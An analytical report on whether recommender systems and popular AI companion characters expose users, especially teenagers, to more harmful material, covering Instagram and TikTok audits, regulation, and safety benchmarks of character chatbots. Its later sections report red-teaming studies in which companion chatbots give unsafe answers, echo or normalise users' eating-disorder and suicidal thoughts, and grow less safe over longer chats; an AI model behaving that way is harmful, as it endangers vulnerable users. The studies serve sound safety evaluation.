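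According to the Taiwanese journalist 段's summary of the Reuters report, such posts made up 10.5 per cent of those shown to the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, and 3.3 per cent of those shown to the others. Material that Meta classes as mature themes, risky behaviour, or violence and suffering made up 27 per cent of the posts the first group saw, and they saw nearly twice as much of it as the others did.

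If the other 926 teenagers all belong to the comparison group, and everyone saw a similar number of posts, such posts made up 4.7 per cent of what the average teenager saw, and the 223, who were 19 per cent of the sample, saw 43 per cent of the material. That is less concentrated than in the example above, but the 10.5 per cent figure for the 223 is an average. Such posts could have made up about a tenth of what each of them saw, or half of what 35 of them saw, with the other 188 seeing about as many as teenagers who felt fine.

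Meta's researchers stressed that they had found only a correlation, and that some teenagers may have looked for these posts. The posts may make teenagers feel worse, teenagers who feel bad may linger on them and be shown more, or both. In internal research from March 2020, quoted in a U.S. House of Representatives (2021) committee record, Meta's staff had already described a similar risk, warning that Instagram's Explore page, which an algorithm fills, can send users deep into harmful content.

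A third factor, such as sex, could also produce the gap. Suppose such posts make up 9 per cent of what girls see and 1 per cent of what boys see, regardless of how they feel, and that 35 per cent of girls and 5 per cent of boys often feel bad about their bodies. In a sample with equal numbers of girls and boys, the posts would make up 8 per cent of what teenagers who often feel bad see and about 4 per cent of what the rest see, even though the posts and the feelings would be unrelated within each sex.

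To find out whether the posts cause the feelings, Meta would have to show fewer of these posts to a random half of the teenagers who felt bad, then survey both halves again later. The study also can't show how much of the gap the ranking causes, because teenagers may follow different accounts and search for different things.

The correlation shows that the teenagers likely to cope worst with material that parents and outside experts consider risky are shown a disproportionate amount of it. That gives a platform a reason to show them less, even if their unhappiness came first. Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, said the study showed that the company was committed to understanding young people's experiences, and pointed to its plan to align what teenagers see with PG-13 film standards.

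### Test accounts on Instagram

Outside researchers don't have Meta's data, so they create accounts and record what Instagram recommends. As with sock puppets on YouTube, these tests show what a user who behaves a certain way could see, but not how many users behave that way.

For *Dangerous by Design*, the Tech Transparency Project and the campaign group Reset used adult and teenage test accounts that showed an interest in getting thin. Instagram's recommendations to both groups included accounts full of images of severely underweight women, and many of those accounts openly promoted anorexia and bulimia. Blavity's *Instagram's Algorithm Could Be Encouraging Pro-Anorexia Messaging to At-Risk Teens* reports that the findings came out in December 2021, hours before Instagram's head was due to testify in the Senate. Shortly afterwards, Instagram announced changes to its recommendations for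 teenagers and plans for parental controls.

Instagram later introduced Teen Accounts, which limit sensitive content by default. For Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds*, five members of a youth coalition tested these limits with five new accounts over two weeks. Instagram recommended sexual content to all five accounts, and content about body image or disordered eating to four. Four participants said they had distressing experiences.

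A result of five out of five accounts is compatible with any true rate above about 50 per cent. Seeing at least one harmful post is also a weak criterion, as it was for the YouTube sock puppets. Even an ordinary user in the example above would have an 86 per cent chance of meeting it within 1,000 posts. The test is good evidence that Instagram's default filter lets some of this material through, but it doesn't show whether a feed contained one such post or many.

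The Antisemitism Research Center, part of the campaign group Combat Antisemitism Movement, tested Instagram accounts that did not look for harmful material. According to JNS's *Instagram algorithm steers users toward antisemitic content within days, watchdog says*, the accounts engaged only with mainstream self-improvement content, but Instagram showed them antisemitic conspiracy theories within days. J-Wire's *Instagram algorithm pushes users toward antisemitic content within days, watchdog warns* adds that such posts sometimes appeared in the first browsing session and took up a growing share of the feed. Instagram showed similar antisemitic themes, and occasionally identical videos, to accounts that started from different interests.

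If Instagram shows the same posts to very different users before it has much data about them, it may be choosing those posts because they are popular across the platform. This would fit the Bluesky experiment, in which posts from accounts that users did not follow were more often toxic.

An earlier study by the same centre followed 100 antisemitic posts that Instagram recommended over 96 hours. The Algemeiner's *Instagram Pushes Antisemitic Videos to Hundreds of Millions of Users, Report Finds* (2026) reports that they received a total of 5.3 million likes and 3.8 million shares. The figures show that some antisemitic posts draw many likes and shares on Instagram, but not how common such posts are in users' feeds, because the researchers selected only antisemitic posts and did not count the rest.

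### Searching and lingering on a new account

*Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a test published in November 2026 by the Nexus Project, a group that studies antisemitism. The group opened several new Instagram accounts and searched for terms related to Jewish people. On one account, the first result for "synagogue" was an AI-generated video of a rabbi welcoming the Antichrist, which had over a million views. After the group watched antisemitic Reels (Instagram's short videos) for less than an hour, nearly the whole feed was antisemitic. More than half of this content came from verified accounts.

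In *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account*, Harrison Dupré (2026) repeated the test with one account. She searched for "synagogue", "Jewish people", "rabbi" and "Judaism", and got both ordinary posts about Jewish culture and hateful ones. Antisemitic conspiracy theories reached her home feed within 20 minutes and filled it within an hour. When she repeated the searches, almost all the results were bigoted. Videos about racial pseudoscience, hostility to Muslims and misogyny followed, although she had not searched for any of these.

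Harrison Dupré did not like, share or follow anything, but she tapped on some of the hateful posts and scrolled through several accounts that shared them. The Nexus Project went further and watched a series of antisemitic videos. Both tests therefore show how quickly Instagram responds to attention, but not that a search for "synagogue" alone is enough to fill a feed with hatred.

New accounts react strongly because there is little else to go on. A recommender might estimate a user's interest in a topic by combining the user's own viewing with that of the average user:

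estimated interest = (k × m + videos watched on the topic) / (k + all videos watched)

Here m is the topic's share of the average user's viewing and k is how many videos that average counts for. If m is 0.2 per cent and k is 20, a new user who watches 30 videos, 10 of them antisemitic, gets an estimate of 20 per cent. Someone who had already watched 3,000 videos, 6 of them antisemitic, and then watches the same 30 gets 0.5 per cent. Real recommenders usually give recent behaviour more weight, so the older account's estimate would rise more than this, but still less than the new account's.

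Meta objected that opening an account to engage with certain content is "not representative of any genuine, legitimate use case". This is a fair objection to using the tests to estimate what most people see, but a weaker defence against the charge that Instagram recommends such posts at all. Meta's rules forbid claims that Jewish people control financial, political or media institutions, yet such posts appeared in both search results and recommendations in the tests. Every real user also starts with a new account, often as a teenager.

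Meta also told Harrison Dupré that the Nexus Project's report contained factual inaccuracies, that it had not removed any protections specific to antisemitism, and that the prevalence of hateful conduct had stayed consistent since 2025. Prevalence is an average over everything people view. If 1 user in 1,000 saw hateful content in half of their feed and nobody else saw any, for instance, the platform would report a prevalence of 0.05 per cent. So Meta's figure and the Nexus Project's could both be right. Meta's figure also depends on which posts its rules count as hateful, and Meta loosened some of its rules in January 2025.

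### What a controlled audit would need

A controlled audit would run several groups of accounts at the same time, with fixed rules for what each account does. For the Nexus Project's question, four groups would go a long way:

| Group | Searches | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A | Terms about Judaism | Watches hateful posts to the end, skips others |
| B | Terms about Judaism | Watches every post for the same few seconds |
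| C | Terms about Christianity | Watches hateful posts to the end, skips others |
| D | None | Watches every post for the same few seconds |

Comparing A with B would show the effect of lingering, and comparing B with D would show the effect of searching. Comparing A with C would show whether searches about Judaism lead to more hateful posts than searches about another religion. The Nexus Project's accounts resemble A, so its test can't separate these effects. The auditors would also have to record every post, including harmless ones, and have the posts labelled by people who don't know which group each came from.

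Each group needs quite a few accounts because two accounts that behave the same way can get different recommendations. Suppose 8 of 10 accounts in one group end up with mostly hateful feeds, compared with 3 of 10 in another. Even if the groups did not differ, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7 per cent of the time.

Researchers have run similar tests on TikTok, but for political content rather than harmful material. *TikTok’s recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) reports 323 experiments that used accounts in Texas, New York and Georgia to watch about 394,000 videos between April and November 2024. The researchers first played videos favouring one party on each account, then recorded what TikTok recommended.

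*Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* describes how three language models labelled the videos and researchers checked the labels against human judgements. Accounts that had started with Republican videos got about 11.5 per cent more material from their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts got about 7.5 per cent more from the other side, most of it attacking Democrats. The researchers then built 48 models to test whether differences in likes, comments and shares could explain the gap.

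The same design would work for videos about sadness or dieting. The researchers would compare accounts that linger on sad videos with accounts that linger on, for example, cookery videos, and measure how much of each feed the topic takes up after a day, a week and a month.

### TikTok's test of its own safety update

TikTok has run a much larger experiment on real users. In 2021 it changed its recommender to make long runs of similar, potentially harmful videos less likely. It withheld the change from a control group of 10 per cent of its US users, about 15 million people, for up to a year. TikTok described the test in an internal document from March 2023, which Bloomberg obtained. The Next Web's *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (2026) summarises the document. According to Bloomberg, TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed made the app less "sticky".

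The control group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok's staff reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. They found that 73 per cent had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but did not break TikTok's rules, and that almost 10 per cent did break them. If these figures are right, he was exposed to far more of this material than the heavily exposed group in the example. An audit that counted only rule-breaking videos would have missed most of it, although some of the 73 per cent may have been meant to comfort people.

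TikTok had chosen the test's control group at random, so comparing the groups could show what the update changed. One person's feed can't show this, because it might have filled up in a similar way with the update switched on. In August 2026 two US senators asked TikTok for the full results, including the differences between the groups, in a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026). They also asked whether TikTok had ever dropped or weakened a safety feature because it reduced engagement.

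The control group was much larger than a safety test needed. If the update halved the share of users whose feeds were mostly about sadness, from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, two groups of 100,000 people would have been enough to detect the change. About 200 users without the update would have had such feeds, compared with about 100 with it, a difference too large to be due to chance. Withholding the update from 100,000 people would have left about 100 of them with feeds that it would have prevented, compared with about 15,000 if it was withheld from 15 million.

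A group of 15 million users is large enough to detect a change in average viewing time of less than 0.1 per cent, assuming the standard deviation of viewing times is close to the average, as it is in most such data. This fits the claim that TikTok was interested in stickiness, although companies also keep large control groups out of habit.

TikTok's document recommended reducing control groups to less than 1 per cent of users and tests to seven days. That would expose fewer people to the risk, but a week may be too short to see harmful material build up in a feed. A former leader in TikTok's safety team told Bloomberg that the company should also have excluded minors and suicide videos from the test. TikTok called the test routine and said it had since refined its methods. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) quotes a company statement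 that it continued to invest significantly in detecting and removing content that breaks its rules, though this would not have affected the 73 per cent.

### Court cases in the United States

Nasca's parents sued TikTok in 2023, and a judge dismissed the case in 2025 under Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. An appeal is pending. Other families have argued that the product's design harmed their children, regardless of what users posted. In March 2026 a California jury accepted such an argument and found YouTube and Instagram negligent for targeting children with addictive features. It awarded one plaintiff $6 million. TikTok and Snap had settled just before the trial.

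The verdict shows that a jury can accept a claim about a product's design, but it does not measure how much harmful content appeared in anyone's feed, because a feature such as endless scrolling can be addictive whatever the videos are about. Four state attorneys general took Meta to trial in August 2026 on a similar claim, that it deliberately made its products addictive to minors. The Kids Online Safety Act, which the two senators are sponsoring, passed a Senate committee that month. Reddick thought the bill was unlikely to become law in the current session, because legislators disagree about whether companies should have a legal duty to prevent foreseeable harm.

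### The UK rules: keeping listed content out of children's feeds

Britain's Online Safety Act, whose duties towards children took effect in 2025, requires platforms to prevent children from encountering pornography and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Platforms must also protect children from abusive, hateful or violent material, bullying and dangerous challenges. Under codes of practice from Ofcom, the regulator, a platform whose recommender poses a significant risk should filter the first group of content out of children's feeds and give the second group less prominence.

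A platform can only do this if it knows which users are children. In July 2026 Ofcom began investigating whether TikTok was protecting children as the law requires, with a focus on how it checks users' ages. TikTok infers age partly from behaviour. *TikTok’s child safety measures* (2026), a report on the ChinaTechNews website, quotes an Ofcom director as saying that the regulator's guidance does not list this as an effective method. TikTok said it was confident it met its obligations. If Ofcom disagrees, it can impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of revenue, whichever is greater.

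Ofcom also told other social media companies that rely on age inference to adopt better methods without delay or prove that their current ones work, according to La Télé's *Londres ouvre une enquête sur TikTok pour protection des enfants* (2026). In October, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Meta had properly assessed the risks of Instants, a new Instagram feature, before launching it. Both cases concern steps that come before ranking, and neither measures how much harmful content children see.

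A list of forbidden content is useful because a regulator can check a feed against it. It works less well for a video about loneliness, which may be harmless or even helpful by itself but harmful to someone who has already watched hundreds like it that day.

### The EU rules: assessing and reducing the risks of a recommender

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the risks created by their design, including their recommender systems. These risks include harm to minors and to users' mental health. Platforms must also take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, so a platform can break the law even if every video it shows is legal.

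On 6 November 2026 the Commission used this approach against TikTok's "For You" feed. It reasoned, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, that the more a user interacts with one kind of content, the more of it TikTok recommends, which can be harmful when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. TikTok had identified some of the risks itself, but the Commission said the company had not analysed them properly or put suitable safeguards in place.

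TikTok rejected the Commission's preliminary findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). Outsiders can't easily judge the findings because the Commission keeps its test methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. Its sample of 20,000 videos is about what one person watching 540 a day would see in just over five weeks. That may be enough to show that the feed can fill with one topic, but it is too few to estimate how many Europeans have such a feed.

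The Commission also tested the options TikTok gives users for changing what they see. It found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. Computer scientists at Northwestern University independently found that users' signals change the feed only temporarily, according to Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026).

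One possible reason topics return after a user taps "not interested" is that recommenders gradually discount old behaviour. Suppose the tap lowers the score for sad videos by 10 points, and the effect halves with every 100 videos watched. After 500 videos, which a heavy user can watch in a day, only 0.3 points of that reduction are left. If the user has lingered on a few sad videos in the meantime, the topic comes back.

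New York State alleges something more serious in its lawsuit against TikTok, that the company gave thousands of users, including children, versions of its safety tools that did nothing (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). The tools included "Algo Refresh", which is supposed to reset recommendations. If this is true, some people tried to escape a harmful feed with tools that could not help them.

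The November finding is the Commission's third against TikTok in 2026. The first, in February, was about addictive design. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists the features at issue as endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA* adds that the Commission considered TikTok's screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss and its parental controls too demanding for parents. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports that in July the Commission made similar preliminary findings against Instagram and Facebook, including on personalised recommendations.

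A preliminary finding does not oblige a platform to change anything. IT-Online explains that the company can first examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, and that the Commission consults a board of national regulators. The Commission can then issue a final decision and fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, that could be as much as $12 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*.

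The Commission wants TikTok to base its recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, rather than on signals such as viewing time. This should help people who linger on sad videos but would prefer not to see them. It would do less for a teenager with an eating disorder who asks for diet videos. Limiting how many similar videos appear in a row might work better in that case.

In September 2026 the Commission also proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Under this wording, a platform could comply by adding a survey term to its ranking formula with a weight too small to change the order of any feed. Most large platforms already use some other signals, such as surveys and quality penalties.

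## AI character platforms: are popular characters less safe?

A TikTok video is the same for everyone who watches it, so TikTok can check it before recommending it. On an AI character platform, users choose among chatbots with different personas, and a large language model writes new replies in every chat. A character with an innocent profile can still give dangerous answers, and often only the user will see them. Researchers therefore have to question the characters themselves to find out whether popular ones are less safe.

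### How people find a character

On Character.AI, the best known of these platforms, a creator only has to supply a name and a greeting, the message that opens each chat. Creators can also add a personality and a history, and the language model uses this text to play the character. Characters are public by default. Replika, an AI companion app, gives each user a single companion instead.

Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025) explain in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* that visitors first see a default listing of characters. Most platforms ask new users whether they want male or female characters and whether to hide those meant for adult content. A character's profile page shows how many chats or messages it has received from all users. This count, a measure of engagement, is the main public sign of popularity.

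Lee and Joseph (2026), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, collected about 3 million characters between July 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 1.6 per cent accounted for over 80 per cent of all interactions. Four of the ten most popular characters, including the anime villain Sukuna and a school bully called Alice, greet the user with an insult or a threat. These four received about half of the ten characters' 2.6 billion chats. A character called Psychologist, also in the top ten, received 197 million chats.

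Greetings often give the user the weaker role. Two students who did not know the purpose of Lee and Joseph's study judged 300 greetings each. They found the user less powerful than the characters in 42.8 per cent of cases and more powerful in 16.8 per cent. Lee and Joseph point out that romance fiction has long used similar plots. Their crawl started with creators featured on the homepage, so it may over-represent popular characters. A greeting is also weak evidence of how a character would respond to a harmful request, such as one for help with fraud.

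### Putting 5,000 questions to 16 platforms

Wei and colleagues tested this on 16 of the most visited platforms, ranging from Character.AI and JanitorAI, with over 100 million visits a month each, to Botify AI, with about 500,000. From each platform they took the 100 most popular characters and a random 100 of the others in the default listing, with roughly equal numbers of male and female characters.

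The questions came from SALAD-Bench, a collection of safety tests in 16 categories such as fraud, defamation, adult content and dangerous information. The team divided 5,000 questions at random into 100 lists of 50 and gave one list to each popular character, then divided them again for the random set of characters. The team opened a new chat for each question and asked it twice in a row, because some platforms cut answers short and some characters always begin with a fixed reply. MD-Judge, an automated judge, rated the two answers together on a scale from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as unsafe.

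unsafety score = number of questions answered unsafely / number of questions asked

Characters meant to produce adult content were not penalised for doing so in answer to the adult-content questions.

The platforms scored 65.1 per cent on average, compared with 17.7 per cent for ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Platform scores ranged from just under 39 per cent for LoveScape to 80 per cent for Joyland, while every general model scored below 25 per cent. The gap was especially large for questions about unfair portrayals of social groups and about false beliefs, where the general models scored close to zero and the typical platform about 60 per cent. Characters that were not supposed to produce adult content did so for 46 per cent of the questions in that category.

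These figures don't mean that two thirds of replies in ordinary chats are unsafe. The team used SALAD-Bench's "attack-enhanced" questions, which draw more unsafe answers than its other questions. It also asked each question twice, which gave a character two chances to answer unsafely. If each answer independently had a 40 per cent chance of being unsafe, 64 per cent of pairs would contain at least one unsafe answer.

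The general models were tested the same way but did not play characters. The comparison therefore combines the effect of role-play with that of the platforms' own models, many of which have been fine-tuned for less restricted dialogue. Researchers would have to give the same characters to a general model to separate the two effects.

Errors by the judge probably don't explain the high scores. Wei and colleagues compared its verdicts with their own on 500 answers, and their accuracy figures imply that it caught 88 per cent of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 19 per cent of the safe ones. Correcting for these errors with the method used earlier for YouTube classifiers raises the platforms' average only from 65 to 67 per cent. The same errors would shrink a true difference of 0.14 between two groups of characters to a measured 0.1. But the judge may be more likely to flag an answer in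 a villain's voice, which would exaggerate the difference between villains and other characters.

### How large the popularity gap is

Popular characters scored as less safe than randomly selected ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on 8. In the clearest cases, the difference reached about 0.1, or five more unsafe answers in 50.

A sign test shows how surprising the 13 would be if popularity had nothing to do with safety. Each platform would then be like a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3, in either direction, would be

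2 × (560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.02

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get 13, 14, 15 or 16 heads in 16 tosses. The calculation treats the platforms as independent, but they may not be, because several could use the same base model and creators can post similar characters on more than one site. However, chance alone would produce, on average, fewer than one significant difference in 16 at the 5 per cent level, so eight is strong evidence that the link is real on at least some platforms.

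The eight platforms without a significant difference may still have a smaller one. For example, if characters' scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, comparing 100 characters with another 100 would miss a true difference of 0.04 about half the time. Fifty questions are also too few to judge a single character. The number of unsafe answers from a character that answers 65 per cent of all questions unsafely would typically vary by three or four between lists of 50, so five extra could easily be due to chance.

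A difference of 0.1 is modest compared with the 0.4 between the safest and least safe platforms. A user who wants safer answers would gain more by switching from Joyland to LoveScape than by avoiding popular characters. Wei and colleagues suggest that strict safety measures might make characters less appealing, giving platforms little incentive to adopt them. But LoveScape has nearly three times as many visits as Joyland, and JanitorAI, which had the highest refusal rate of the 16, is one of the two most visited. Three platforms don't establish a trend, but they show that a platform can be safer or refuse more often than its rivals and still attract a large audience.

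Even a modest difference in safety between popular and other characters affects what users see, because most chats are with popular characters. Suppose the most popular 1.6 per cent of characters give unsafe answers to 70 per cent of risky questions and the others to 60 per cent. A user who chose characters at random would get unsafe answers to about 60 per cent of risky questions. If 80 per cent of chats are with the popular characters, the average across actual chats is 68 per cent, an amplification of 1.13 relative to random choice.

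### Adult content and villains

Popular characters might be less safe because of the kinds of characters people like. Wei and colleagues had a language model label every character's personality, occupation and relationship to the user. To compare characters across platforms, they subtracted each platform's overall score from the scores of its characters.

| Characters | Average difference from their platform's score |
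|---|---|
| Villains, members of criminal groups, sex workers | More than +0.15 |
| Cruel, vain or corrupt | About +0.13 |
| The user's enemy | +0.08 |
| The user's lover (paramour) | +0.07 |
| The user's friend | −0.04 |
| The user's acquaintance | −0.05 |
| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic | About −0.10 |
| Children | −0.10 |

Adult-content characters also scored as less safe than others on all nine platforms that have both kinds, and the difference was significant on five. The scoring allowed characters to talk about sex, so sexual content alone does not explain the difference. Wei and colleagues suspect that optimising a model or its prompts for adult content weakens its safeguards in other areas.

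If popular characters are more often meant for adults, that could explain only part of why they scored as less safe. They scored as less safe than random characters on 13 of the 16 platforms. On seven of the 16, all characters have the same adult-content status, so the popular and random sets can't differ in it. At least four of the 13 platforms must be among these seven.

*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that popular characters are more often violent. The study compared 1,468 of the most popular English-language characters on Character.AI with 1,000 drawn at random from a collection of 5.8 million. The typical popular character had about 29 million interactions, and the typical random one had about 800.

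| What the creator's text contained | Popular characters | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| A power imbalance | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Unhealthy attachment, such as obsessive jealousy | 18% | 9% |
| The mafia or other organised crime | 8% | 3% |

The samples are large enough to rule out chance as an explanation for these differences, but popular characters also have more detailed texts, which give researchers more chances to find violence. For example, 23 per cent of popular characters' texts give an age, compared with 16 per cent of random ones. If the random characters' texts left out violence to the same relative extent as age, correcting for this would raise their violence figure from 12 per cent to about 18 per cent, much closer to the popular characters' 22 per cent.

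Combining the Character.AI results with the personality scores gives a rough estimate of how much villains contribute to the popularity gap. Cruel characters score about 0.15 higher than the rest of their platform. If 22 per cent of popular characters and 12 per cent of random ones are cruel, this difference adds only 0.10 × 0.15, or 0.015, to the gap. For cruel characters alone to produce a gap of 0.1, their share would have to be about 67 percentage points higher in the popular set than in the random set. Villains therefore probably explain only a small part of the largest gaps, though several traits together could explain more.

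### Users' tastes, ranking or age

Even if popular characters really are less safe, ranking need not be the cause. A character's message count depends on how long it has been listed, how often the platform shows it, how often people who see it start a chat, and how long they stay:

messages = days listed × times shown per day × chance of starting a chat × messages per chat

In this invented example, a cruel character gets twice as many messages as a gentle one for three different reasons.

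| Character | Days listed | Times shown per day | Chance of starting a chat | Messages per chat | Total messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 100 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 40,000 |
| Cruel, and users prefer it | 100 | 1,000 | 4% | 20 | 80,000 |
| Cruel, and the platform shows it more | 100 | 2,000 | 2% | 20 | 80,000 |
| Cruel, and older | 200 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 80,000 |

The profile page shows only the total, so outsiders can't tell these cases apart. Changing the ranking would help a lot if the platform is promoting cruel characters, but much less if users search for them by name. If cruel characters have high counts only because they are older, the counts are not evidence of users' taste or of the ranking's effect.

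There is good evidence that many users want such characters. Kieserman and colleagues also analysed 2,078 Reddit posts about Character.AI and found far more complaints that characters were not sexual enough than that they were too sexual. Some users said they wanted intense stories. People who post on Reddit may not be typical users, but the popularity of mafia bosses in romance novels suggests that the taste for such characters doesn't depend on a platform's ranking.

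Ranking could amplify a slight preference for some characters over others. If a platform puts characters with high counts at the top of its listing, more people see them and their counts rise further, as happens to widely shared articles in the model by Germano and colleagues. Creators can also see which characters do well and make similar ones. But the studies of character platforms don't measure how often each character appears in the listing, so they can't show how much this loop contributes.

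The default listing may also bias the comparison, because Wei and colleagues drew their "random" characters from it. If the listing already favours less safe characters, the random set is less safe than the platform's typical character and the measured gap is too small. The gap is too large if the platform removes questionable characters from the listing. Kieserman and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling from a much larger collection and also found more violence among popular characters, but they studied what creators wrote, not how the characters answered.

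Age is the least convincing explanation. Popularity builds up over time, and older characters may come from a period with looser rules. But a character's replies normally come from the model that the platform uses now, so tighter safeguards in the model would affect old and new characters alike, and only the creator's text would remain from the earlier period. Researchers could test this by comparing characters created in the same month, or by counting only recent chats.

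A platform could largely settle whether users' tastes or the ranking makes cruel characters popular by showing one group of users the listing in random order, as TipTop did with posts. Cruel characters would still get twice as many chats per showing if users' tastes were responsible, but would lose that advantage if the ranking were. Outside researchers could get partial evidence by recording the listing every day and checking whether characters gain chats faster after moving up.

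### Long conversations and fiction

Testing a character with a single question can be misleading, because few users open a chat by asking for help with a crime. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten general-purpose models in conversations of different lengths. Each model played a companion, while another model played a user who tried to draw out a particular kind of harm, such as manipulation or encouragement of self-harm. On average, 9.8 per cent of conversations with one exchange were unsafe, rising to 19.7 per cent with three, 25.1 per cent with five and 28.1 per cent with seven.

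Part of that rise is automatic, since more replies mean more chances to fail. In the seven-exchange conversations, about 5 per cent became unsafe at the first reply, nearly 6 per cent at each of the second and third, 4 per cent at each of the fourth and fifth, and 2 per cent at each of the sixth and seventh, so companions did not become steadily more dangerous as the chat went on. But five in six of the unsafe conversations were still safe after the first reply, and a single-question test of the same chats would have missed them.

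Conversation length also affects the link between popularity and safety. Some platforms measure popularity by counting messages, so a character that keeps people talking becomes popular, and its users see more replies. These users could see more unsafe replies even if popular characters were no less safe per reply.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, by Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), tested live products with simulated users who were thinking about or planning suicide. Between May and July 2026, the team ran 120 conversations of 20 exchanges with each chatbot, including three Character.AI characters. A language model checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as confirming a harmful belief or discouraging contact with other people.

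| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI: therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI: bully | 86.7% |
| Character.AI: best friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The bully was hardly worse than the best friend, and the therapist had the highest rate, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. In the single-question results, by contrast, the user's enemies scored 0.12 higher than friends. One character per role is a very small sample. The therapist was also at a disadvantage because one of the nine behaviours is replacing professional care, which a character playing a therapist can hardly avoid. Two of the six experts who reviewed the criteria disagreed with the definition of that behaviour.

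A chatbot's friendly manner can contribute to harmful replies. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026), simulated users with conditions such as depression, anxiety and eating disorders talked to Replika. Its replies mostly expressed curiosity and care, and hardly ever disapproval. Of 1,674 replies, 15.2 per cent were harmful, often because Replika echoed or normalised what the user had said. The rate reached 62.5 per cent when users with eating disorders talked about making up for food they had eaten. A supplementary check on Character.AI found a similar tendency to go along with the user's feelings.

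These tests suggest that a character's cruelty is a poor predictor of whether it is dangerous for someone in distress. Character.AI's popular Psychologist might handle questions about fraud well but respond badly to a user in crisis. If so, demoting villains would improve a platform's average safety score but do little for its most vulnerable users.

Unsafe answers can also be legitimate fiction. Wei and colleagues say they don't want to eliminate all unsafe conversations, because a world of inoffensive characters would lack depth. A user may want a villain to threaten the hero, for example. But working instructions for fraud are dangerous even when a fictional character gives them. Typical platforms scored about 80 per cent on security threats, on illegal activities and on persuasion and manipulation. Researchers could separate offensive fiction from dangerous advice by comparing popular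 and random characters on each category of question. A popularity gap that came mainly from insults would matter much less than one that came from usable criminal advice.

### Finding less safe characters automatically

Platforms can't put 50 questions to each of several million characters every week, so Wei and colleagues trained a classifier that uses a character's popularity, adult-content status and labelled traits to predict whether it is less safe. They called a character "unsafer" if its score was at least one standard deviation above the average and "safer" if it was below the average. They left out the characters in between.

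The best version had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged characters that really are unsafer, with recall, the share of unsafer characters that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

That is a good result for a classifier that never sees a character's answers, but leaving out the middle group made the task easier. If scores follow a bell curve, about 160 of 1,000 characters are unsafer, 340 are in the middle and 500 are safer. With precision and recall both at 0.81, the classifier would flag about 130 of the unsafer characters and 30 of the safer ones. If it also flagged half of the middle group, only 39 per cent of the 330 flagged characters would be unsafer.

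Precision of 39 per cent may be good enough for choosing which characters to test properly, but not for removing them. Wei and colleagues suggest using the predictions to warn users, to help creators see the effect of what they write, and to let people filter search results and recommendations. However, their classifiers for single categories are less accurate. The best classifier for adult content has an F1 of only 0.59, so its warnings would often be wrong.

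Popularity was one of the most useful features for predicting some kinds of harm, even though the classifier also had each character's adult-content status and personality. This is a further sign that those traits don't fully explain the link between popularity and safety.

### Australia's rules, and use after restrictions

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has examined the safeguards on these services in more detail than the academic studies have. In October 2025 it required Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi to explain how they had protected children between July and September that year, and their answers appear in its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. In a survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 8 per cent had used an AI companion and 5 per cent had used Character.AI.

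None of the four companies had a robust way to check users' ages. Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to help when those users mentioned self-harm. Chub AI and Nomi had no dedicated safety staff, and Chai had the equivalent of 6.5 people. Character.AI had 37, or about one for every 540,000 monthly users if it still had 20 million.

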